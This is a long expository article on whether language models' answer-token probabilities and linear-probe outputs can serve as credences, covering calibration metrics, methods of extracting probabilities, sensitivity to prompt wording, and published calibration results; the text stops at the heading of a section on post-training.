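# Can language models' answer probabilities and linear probes serve as credences?

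## What must a number do to be usable as a credence?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. When the text is a question, some of that probability falls on answers. For example, a model may put 0.8 on "True" and 0.2 on "False". Researchers can also fit a simple classifier to the numbers computed inside the model as it processes a question, and the classifier returns a probability that an answer is right. Both methods produce a number between 0 and 1, the same range as a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition. This resemblance can lead people to use the model's numbers as credences by acting on them, combining them with other evidence, or crediting the model with believing things to that degree.

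Whether a language model's answer probabilities or a linear probe's outputs can serve as credences depends on properties that a number between 0 and 1 can easily lack. Developers seldom report on these properties. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

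### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of the example model in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) holds 50,257 of them. The model first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, a stack of layers then updates each vector by adding to it, partly with information from earlier tokens. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, and the product contains one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

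P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the terms sum to 1, so the next-token probabilities obey the rules of probability. This is guaranteed only for probabilities about which token comes next.

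Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum, so ln(P(i)/P(j)) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)/τ. At temperature 1, if the logit for "True" is 2 higher than the logit for "False", "True" is about 7.4 times as probable. If no other token had any probability, "True" would have a probability of 0.88.

For an answer of several tokens, the model's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which here gives 0.71. The same output therefore has two different candidates for its confidence, and neither formula takes into account whether the answer is true. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that logits encode how likely the model is to select the next token, which need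 not match what the sentence means.

### What a linear probe computes

The vectors inside the model, its activations, may carry information that the output does not show. A linear probe is a logistic regression that tries to read such information off:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The vector h is the model's activation at some layer and token. The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight from the list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the logistic function to convert the total into a number p between 0 and 1. Solving for the total gives w·h + b = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the probe's raw score is a log-odds. This scale matters again for Bayes' rule below.

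*LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's behaviour, contains a typical recipe. For every question the researchers take one right answer and one wrong one, the wrong one from the model's own mistakes where it has made any. They run question and answer through the model, record the activation at the last token in each layer, and fit a separate probe to each layer with "right" or "wrong" as the label. They keep the layer whose probe best separates right from wrong on a development set. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise a penalty on bad predictions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes it out for probes that sort sentences by grammaticality:

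−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 or 0. The log loss is the negative average of the bracketed part. The term α‖w‖² penalizes large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in its training examples.

A probe's training labels determine what event its probability refers to. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained a probe at the end of each option in multiple-choice science questions to predict whether the model would select that option. Its output is the probability that the model will choose the option, so the probe succeeds even when it correctly predicts a wrong choice. The *LUMOS* probe is instead trained to predict correctness. The two probabilities would agree only to the extent that the model picks correct answers.

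### What a credence is

Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies such degrees of belief, has two core norms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The first, probabilism, requires credences to be coherent. Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, a person's credences in them should be non-negative and sum to 1, and their credence in any proposition should equal the sum of their credences in the possibilities where it is true. The second, conditionalization, governs how credences change. A person who learns some evidence should reduce their credence in the possibilities it rules out to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor.

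The best-known argument for coherence concerns betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation would consider $75 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it is false. Buying both bets costs $105 and always returns $100. Another argument treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false. Lowering the two credences to 0.725 and 0.275 makes them sum to 1 and slightly reduces their total squared distance from the truth values, whether the proposition is true or false. The total falls from 0.1525 to 0.1513 if it is true and from 1.0525 to 1.0513 if it is false.

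Neither norm concerns how often things happen. A person can be perfectly coherent and still be 99% sure of one falsehood after another, so anyone who relies on a number also wants it to have some connection with frequencies.

### Calibration and the trouble with bins

That connection is calibration. Write S for the score and Y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

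P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

If a score is calibrated, 70% of the answers that receive 0.7 are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly low. No single forecast could have revealed this, because calibration is a property of a score and a population of questions together.

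Calibration is useful for making decisions. If acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as failing to act on a right one, the best policy is to act when the probability of being right exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A calibrated score lets a user apply that threshold directly and adjust it when the relative harms change.

Calibration can be defined in more than one way when there are more than two options. Most work on language models checks only whether the option with the highest probability is right as often as that probability implies. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and stress that it is much weaker than calibration of the whole list of probabilities. A model could meet it and still divide the remaining probability quite wrongly among the other options.

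The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In its ideal form it is the average of |P(Y = 1 | S) − S| over all answers. Since continuous scores almost never repeat exactly, nobody can observe P(Y = 1 | S = s) for each s, and researchers sort the answers into bins of similar score instead:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) |accₖ − confₖ|

Bin k contains nₖ of the N answers, accₖ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and confₖ is the bin's average score. A plot of accₖ against confₖ is called a reliability diagram, and the points for a calibrated score follow its diagonal.

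Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose a score puts 0.6 on half the answers and 0.8 on the other half, but the answers at 0.6 are right 80% of the time and those at 0.8 only 60%. Ten bins of equal width keep the two groups apart and give an ECE of 0.2. With two bins, both groups fall in the same bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting reliability diagrams, warns that overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin in this way.

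Narrow bins err in the other direction. If each bin contains a single answer, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated score near 0.7 shows gaps of 0.3 or 0.7, which average 0.42. Chance deviations never cancel between bins, because the formula takes absolute values. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the choice of bins as a trade-off between bias and variance that must be made separately for each problem. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams look drastically different. The paper's remedy is isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the score rises, so the data determine the bins.

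An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning scheme, and two papers' figures may not be comparable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study of calibration in large models, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. Other work uses bins of equal width.

### Why calibration is not enough

A score can be useless even if its true expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly. A score of 0.6 on every answer is calibrated. A score that gives 0.9 to half the answers and 0.3 to the other half is also calibrated if 90% of the first half and 30% of the second are right. This score is more useful because it singles out the answers that need checking.

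The Brier score registers the difference. It is the mean squared gap between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. For the constant score the sum is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The sorting score earns 0.09 on its confident half and 0.21 on its doubtful half, an average of 0.15. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that account for such differences:

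Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Each k is now a group of answers with the same score pₖ, ȳₖ is the share of that group that is right, and ȳ is the share right overall. The first sum, reliability, measures how far each group's score is from its share of right answers, so despite its name, a high value is bad. The subtracted sum, resolution, grows as the groups' shares move further from the overall share. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions and answers, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here. Both scores have a reliability of zero. The constant score also has a resolution of zero, so its total is 0.24. The sorting score has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, so its total is 0.15.

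The split is exact only when all the scores in each group are equal. An analyst therefore has to bin continuous scores first. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that the three parts then add up to the Brier score of the binned values, which generally differs from the Brier score of the original values. If every score is distinct and nobody bins them, each group has one member, and the split is uninformative because reliability equals the Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty.

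The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score only by reporting p (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 when reporting 0.7 and 0.30 when rounding up to 1, where lower is better. Unlike the Brier score, the log loss has no upper limit, so a single probability of 0 for something that then happens makes the average infinite. One of the four solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare has an infinite log loss but a better Brier score than another of the four (0.184 against 0.193). The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a model that often puts nearly all its probability on one answer is rated well or badly.

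A further measure looks only at order. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC measures discrimination, and any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves it unchanged. Raising the sorting score's 0.9 to 0.98 and its 0.3 to 0.8 therefore doesn't affect its AUROC, but it makes the score much worse by other measures.

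| Score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Sorting: 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Inflated: 0.98 or 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The inflated version has a worse Brier score than the constant, even though it contains all the information in the sorting score. A function that mapped 0.98 back to 0.9 and 0.8 back to 0.3 would recover the sorting score exactly, and recalibration aims to find such a function. No function can do this for the constant score, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC even if its scores can't be used as credences without recalibration. Wong and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in the middle and late layers on a simple colour-copying task, but they scored the options with w·h alone, without b or σ,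 so the scores that ranked the options perfectly were not probabilities.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence also has to take part in reasoning, and for that the odds form of Bayes' rule is the most convenient. The odds of a hypothesis H are P(H)/P(not H). On learning evidence E,

P(H | E)/P(not H | E) = P(H)/P(not H) × P(E | H)/P(E | not H)

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died in 2000, so the odds that a randomly chosen person had died were roughly 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of survivors. Learning that the person was that old multiplies the odds by about 10 and raises the probability of death from 0.9% to 8.2%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.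 Arbital's online explanation *Bayes' rule* recommends this log-odds form for understanding the strength of evidence, because each independent piece adds a fixed amount whatever the starting odds.

A calibrated score is a posterior probability, so it is a mistake to use its odds as a likelihood ratio. The sorting score's 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, but the prior odds on those questions were 1.5 to 1, so the score contributes a factor of 6. Counting answers directly gives the same factor, since 75% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones receive 0.9. A user who has independent grounds for giving a particular answer only a 20% chance should multiply odds of 1 to 4 by 6, which gives a probability of 0.6. Multiplying by 9 would wrongly give 0.69. The constant score is also calibrated, but its factor is exactly 1, so it leaves every prior unchanged.

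The factor of 6 can also be applied only once. Applying it twice, as if it came from two independent witnesses, raises prior odds of 1.5 to 54 instead of 9, which gives a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.9. Treating two probes that read the same activations as independent comes close to this mistake.

### Tests that a number can pass or fail separately

A model's number therefore faces five tests, and passing one does not ensure passing another.

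1. Calibration overall: across a whole set of questions, answers with score s are right a share s of the time.
2. Calibration within kinds of question: the same holds for each topic, format or level of difficulty taken alone, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s, kind = g) = s for every kind g.
3. Discrimination: right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.
4. Coherence: the scores for related propositions fit together. A statement and its negation, put to the model in separate questions, should receive probabilities that sum to 1, and a conjunction should never receive more than either of its parts.
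5. Fitness for a Bayesian update: a user can work out what likelihood ratio the score supplies, knows the base rate already in it, and knows how far it overlaps with the other evidence.

Calibration within kinds of question matters more than its place on the list may suggest, because a score can be calibrated overall and wrong on every kind. Suppose half the questions are about geography, where 90% of the answers are right, and half are sums, where 30% are right. A constant score of 0.6 is then 0.3 too low for geography and 0.3 too high for sums, but the overall ECE is zero because the errors cancel. Bayesians hold that confidence should follow a person's total evidence, so anyone who can see that a question is a sum should not adopt 0.6, which ignores that evidence. The same reasoning applies to a score fitted on one collection of questions and used on another. It also applies to a probe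 trained on exactly one wrong answer for every right one, because its 50% base rate comes from how the training data was constructed.

Coherence is less closely related to the other requirements. The softmax makes the probabilities of the tokens at a single position sum to 1, but it doesn't constrain probabilities across separate prompts, so a model can give a statement 0.75 and its negation 0.30. Conversely, a score that gives 0.5 to every statement and its negation meets the requirement that the two sum to 1, but it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

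### A credence to adopt and a credence to hold

All five tests bear on whether a person may adopt a number as their own credence. They do not require the source of the number to believe anything. Someone with a record of a barometer's readings and the weather that followed can base a well-founded credence about rain on its current reading. Similarly, a user could adopt a probe's output for the kinds of answers on which the probe has a good record. This holds even after recalibration, when the number comes partly from labelled examples that the model never saw.

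Whether the model itself holds a credence is a separate question, which good calibration does not settle. Bad calibration does not rule out a credence either, since people are often overconfident and still have degrees of belief. Subjective Bayesians even permit any coherent starting credences. The number's role in the model would count in favour, for instance if the number changes with evidence and guides what the model does. Philosophers disagree about how much of this belief requires.

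The proposition that the probability is about may also differ. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish P(True), the probability a model gives that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. They regard P(True) as being about the world and P(IK) as being about the model, and they trained models to predict P(IK) with an added classifier. But a classifier that had learned only which questions are hard for everyone would also score well on P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues raise this problem and say they only partly resolve it.

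## How is a probability read from a model's answer tokens, and what does it measure?

A language model computes tens of thousands of next-token probabilities at every step. To get a probability that an answer is right, a researcher has to select some of them and usually rescale or combine them. Four methods are common, and they can give quite different numbers for the same model and question.

### Comparing lettered options

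The simplest method turns the question into a multiple-choice test. Kadavath and colleagues wrote out a question, listed the choices as (A), (B) and (C), ended the prompt with "Answer:", and compared the probabilities of the letters. Each answer then corresponds to a single token. Suppose a model gives A 0.08, B 0.56 and C 0.16, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over the rest of its vocabulary. The researcher drops the rest and divides by the total for the three letters:

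P(B | A, B or C) = 0.56/(0.08 + 0.56 + 0.16) = 0.70

Applying the softmax to the three logits alone gives the same result. Both methods discard the 0.20, which may have gone to the opening of a sentence such as "The answer is", to a refusal, or to an answer missing from the list. A model that gave the three letters probabilities of 0.008, 0.056 and 0.016 would also get 0.70 for B, even though 92% of its probability went to other tokens.

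The rescaled number measures each option only relative to the others, and the numbers sum to 1 even if every option is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing the last option with "none of the above", so that the model had to judge whether any other option was right, not only which was best. Accuracy fell sharply, and their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against the new option. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help.

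### Asking whether a proposed answer is true

The second method takes one answer at a time. The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, such as "George Washington", and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researcher keeps only these two tokens:

P(True) = P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)) = σ(z_A − z_B)

The difference between the two logits is therefore the log-odds that the answer is true, if P(True) is taken at face value. As before, rescaling discards the probability on all other tokens. The model assesses each proposed answer in a separate prompt, so the values of P(True) for rival answers need not sum to 1.

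P(True) has an advantage over the answer's own probability when a question has several right answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use the example "Name any prime number below 208". A model that spread its probability evenly over all 46 such primes would give each one about 0.02, although every one is correct, whereas P(True) could be close to 1 for each.

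However, this format does not guarantee an accurate probability. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to predict the token "True" or "False" after its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, where its median accuracy was 21%. On questions with several right answers, its median accuracy was 65%, but the probability it gave to "True" was far too low.

The P(True) of a given answer to a given question also depends on the rest of the prompt. In one variant, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model five answers it had generated to the same question before asking about one of them. This considerably improved its judgement of short answers.

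### Multiplying over a whole answer

When the model answers in its own words, the researcher can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly that text, so it needs no rescaling. It leaves out the probability of every other text with the same meaning.

Lin and colleagues describe token probabilities as uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim. Someone who says that a vaccine will probably work expresses confidence about the vaccine, not the word "vaccine". A token probability doesn't separate the claim from its wording in this way. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the resulting problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different strings for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability.

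An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the question is "In which country was basketball invented?", and a model would write

- "USA" with probability 0.30
- "United States" with probability 0.28
- "Canada" with probability 0.36
- "England" with probability 0.06.

The most probable single text is "Canada", which is wrong. The right answer has a total probability of 0.58, but neither of its phrasings has more than 0.30. A researcher who compares only "USA" and "Canada", and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, gets 0.30/0.66 = 0.45 for the right answer. The measured probability of the right answer is therefore 0.30, 0.45 or 0.58, depending on the method the researcher uses.

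*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition. For each listed option ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all strings that mean the same, including ℓ itself. The competition is then

Σ_ℓ [P(G(ℓ)) − P(ℓ)]

With "USA" and "Canada" as the options, this is 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28. The paper also shows that competition cannot change which option ranks first when the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the unlisted strings have 0.34 and the gap is 0.06, so the condition fails. Even when it holds, the top option's probability can still be far too low, which matters more than the ranking for anyone who wants a credence.

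Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that divides each option's probability given the question by its probability before the model saw the question. Suppose a prompt that only calls for the name of a country gives "USA" 0.10 and "Canada" 0.15. The corrected scores are then 0.30/0.10 = 3.0 for "USA" and 0.36/0.15 = 2.4 for "Canada", so the right answer now ranks first. The method consistently improved accuracy on a variety of multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, but the scores it produces are ratios and can't be read as probabilities.

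The direct remedy would be to add up the probabilities of all the phrasings. Lin and colleagues note that this is sometimes feasible, but that a complex claim has a vast and ill-defined set of paraphrases. Someone must also decide which texts describe the same state of the world, and the same decision is needed when such probabilities are used in Bayes' rule.

Tokenisation splits probability even when the wording is fixed. The vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "red", "Red", and each of these with a space in front. A researcher who looks up only one of the four can miss much of the probability the model gives to the word.

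### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

In the fourth method, the researcher has the model answer the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same, and takes each group's share of the samples as its probability. This removes the need to list paraphrases in advance. In the basketball example, about 58% of the answers in a large sample would be "USA" or "United States". The method renormalises by dividing each count by the number of samples, and it discards the exact token probabilities and any answer too rare to appear. It is also noisy, since the standard error of a 58% share is about 16 percentage points with 10 samples and about 5 with 100.

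Another model usually has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and its errors affect the resulting probability. Answers can also overlap in meaning without being equivalent. For example, "1991" and "December 1991" are different answers, but both can be correct.

Researchers often summarise the groups in a single figure, semantic entropy, which Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, credit to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar:

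H = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the groups c. For the basketball question, the groups have probabilities 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06, and H is 0.85. Counting the two phrasings as different answers would raise H to 1.25 and make the model look more uncertain than it is. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers to a question vary. Converting it into a probability that an answer is right requires labelled examples.

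Sampling has a further advantage for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Let r be a possible piece of reasoning. The model's overall probability for an answer a to a question q is

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) P(a | q, r)

The token probability read at the end of one response is P(a | q, r), the probability of answer a given the question q and the reasoning r that the model has just written. If that reasoning ends in "so the total is 42", the answer token is almost certain to be 42, even if the model would often reach a different total on other attempts. Sampling many whole responses averages over the reasoning and estimates P(a | q). This is the probability that the model will give the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right.

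### Order and wording

All four methods give a probability conditional on the exact prompt. A credence about who succeeded Arthur Balfour as British prime minister should be the same whether the question is "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" or "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" But the model receives different tokens for each question, and nothing in its architecture makes the two answer distributions equal. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which putting a prompt in lower case, or altering the spaces between its fields, changed the responses dramatically.

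In their own experiment, Cox and colleagues paraphrased 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they drew six answers from GPT-3.5, either all from one phrasing or one from each of six phrasings. They then measured how widely the answers varied in meaning and tested whether this variation separated right answers from wrong ones. Using six phrasings instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.67 to 0.70 on Natural Questions. This is an improvement in discrimination, although Cox and colleagues call it better calibration.

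They also measured what share of the variation was between phrasings. With two phrasings of each TriviaQA question and six samples per phrasing, the share was 34% for the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and 38% for its chat version. They estimate that a model unaffected by phrasing would have shown about 17%. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

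Cox and colleagues propose averaging the answer distributions over paraphrases of a question. If one phrasing gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the average is 0.7. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording, but it treats all phrasings as equally likely, and a different set of paraphrases would give a different average. It does not identify a probability that the model assigns to the answer independently of how the question is worded.

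The order of options also matters, and the most detailed evidence on this comes from a test where the correct probabilities are known.

### When the prompt contains the odds

A bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and someone draws a marble without looking. The probability of red is 99/197, or 50.3%. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o assigned a probability of 99.7% to "red" as the continuation of a sentence of this kind.

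The study used three sets of such problems:

- *Colours*: 165,000 problems about drawing marbles, shirts and similar objects of two colours. The researchers combined five sentence templates with 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours.
- *Word problems*: 33,600 problems with more varied stories, for example lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars.
- *Distributions*: 4,500 problems that ask for a number drawn uniformly from a short interval, so that every whole number in it should be equally probable.

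Lovering and colleagues tested twelve models. Eight had open weights, each in a base and a chat version: Llama-3.1-8B, two versions of Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-1.5 in two sizes and Gemma 2 in two sizes. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The prompts explicitly told the chat models to produce tokens with probabilities that matched the numbers. For each word, the researchers added up the probabilities of the forms with and without a capital letter and a leading space.

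The first check was how much total probability the models put on the valid options. On the colour problems, the base models put only 0.30 to 0.54 on them, and the chat models 0.54 to 1.00. All four OpenAI models reached 1.00 on the colour problems but had lower totals on the word problems.

Next they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the right ones, using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must move to become another. In their worked two-option examples, it equals the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.93 for a model that assigns probability 1 to an option whose right probability is 0.34. The table compares some of the chat models with simple rules that need no language model.

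| Model or rule | Colours | Word problems | Distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on the more numerous option | 0.15 | 0.17 | – |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 100% on the more numerous option | 0.47 | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

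On colours and word problems, every model did worse than the random rule. With two options, that rule always gives each one between roughly 27% and 73%, so it avoids the large errors that come from near-certainty. The models' errors came mostly from being too certain. On the distributions problems, the chat models gave the number they rated most likely 66% of the probability on average, compared with 28% for the base models and an ideal of 23%. OpenAI's models did poorly on word problems partly because the distance also counts probability that fell outside the listed words.

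The position and identity of the answer words often affected the probabilities more than the numbers in the problem did. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 problems, even though half of them had more white objects. When white came first, it tended to put more probability on the colour with more objects. In one problem with 51 purple and 98 white objects, the probability of purple should have been 0.34. GPT-4o mini gave it 0.998, GPT-4 Turbo 0.014 and GPT-4o 0.245. Llama-3.1-8B tended to put more probability on whichever option came second.

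Lovering and colleagues also counted how often each number occurs in a corpus of 3 trillion tokens of ordinary text. When the two numbers in a colour problem differed more in frequency, the base models' errors tended to be larger (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71), while those of the four OpenAI models tended to be smaller (−0.40 to −0.61).

Adding 500 different introductions and 500 new prompt templates for three of the models left the distances about the same or slightly larger. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are best read as describing past models rather than current ones.

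### Matching stated odds and matching accuracy

A single marble problem can show that a model's probability is wrong, because the text determines the right one. Calibration, as the previous section defined it, requires many questions because it compares a score with how often answers are right. The marble test works only for chance events with known odds, so it cannot be used for a question such as who succeeded Balfour.

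By both tests, GPT-4o's token probability was unusable as a credence about the marble. If people drew marbles from such bags, a forecaster who gave red a 99.7% probability each time would be right only about half the time and would badly fail an ordinary calibration test.

The model may still have had the information that the odds were nearly even. A person who must guess one colour, and wants to be right as often as possible, should say "red" every time, even if their credence in red is only 50.2%. A token probability of 99.7% could reflect such a policy. The instructions to give probabilities that matched the numbers count somewhat against this reading, but following them requires a model to control the randomness of its own output, which is a different skill from knowing the odds.

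People also have trouble choosing at random. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers play 44 games of 100 rounds in which the best strategy was to choose heads or tails at random. Only 7% of the human sequences passed a statistical test of randomness, compared with 19% to 43% for three OpenAI models and 98% for a random number generator. The volunteers had technical backgrounds and presumably knew that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so their failure to choose randomly is no evidence that they lacked that credence. The same caution applies when a model fails to choose randomly.

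### Which models expose token probabilities

Developers of the leading commercial models have been restricting access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes a setting that returns the log probability of each token the model writes. A value of −0.357 corresponds to a probability of 0.70. A second setting returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. This is enough to compare four answer letters in most cases, but not to add up the probabilities of every phrasing of an answer. If a letter is missing from the 20, the user learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown.

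OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that level, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that their probabilities are available when they answer without reasoning. Calibration measured in that mode may not carry over to the same model when it reasons first.

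Google has moved in the same direction. Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025) announced log probabilities for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* documented the setting. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail. In another thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. A reply said that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. A more recent Japanese version of the documentation, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, no longer lists the setting.

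Users of these models can still sample repeatedly and count answers. But they may not be able to set the temperature, because OpenAI also tells developers in its guide to remove that setting whenever GPT-6 models reason. The share of samples that give a particular answer depends on the temperature, so it partly reflects the provider's choice.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit at every position. They can also record the activations, which a linear probe needs as input.

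## How well calibrated are answer-token probabilities before and after post-training?

Calibration depends mostly on the model's training. Base models tend to be well calibrated when they answer immediately, and post-training usually makes them overconfident. Researchers have known both facts since 2022, and more recent work explains much of the difference.

### Early measurements on base models

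Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. When the answer options were labelled with letters, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. They were also well calibrated on LogiQA, where their accuracy was low, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and also when the prompt contained five worked examples. Across the BIG-bench tasks, accuracy and calibration showed no noticeable correlation.

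Kadavath and colleagues argue that this success depends on the model seeing the options before it chooses, which prevents competition between phrasings.

Both calibration and accuracy were worse in the "none of the above" test described in the previous section. A model that is well calibrated on listed options may therefore still lack a good credence in a single answer, because that requires judging the answer on its own.

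The True/False format comes closer to that. For each question, the researchers paired the right answer with one randomly chosen wrong option and had the model judge each separately. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The model had more difficulty judging its own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the model could already rank its answers but needed the examples to turn that ranking into accurate probabilities. Its own answers were probably harder to judge because a model's mistakes are answers it rated as probable, whereas a random wrong option is often easy to reject. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at separating right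 answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

### Before and after post-training

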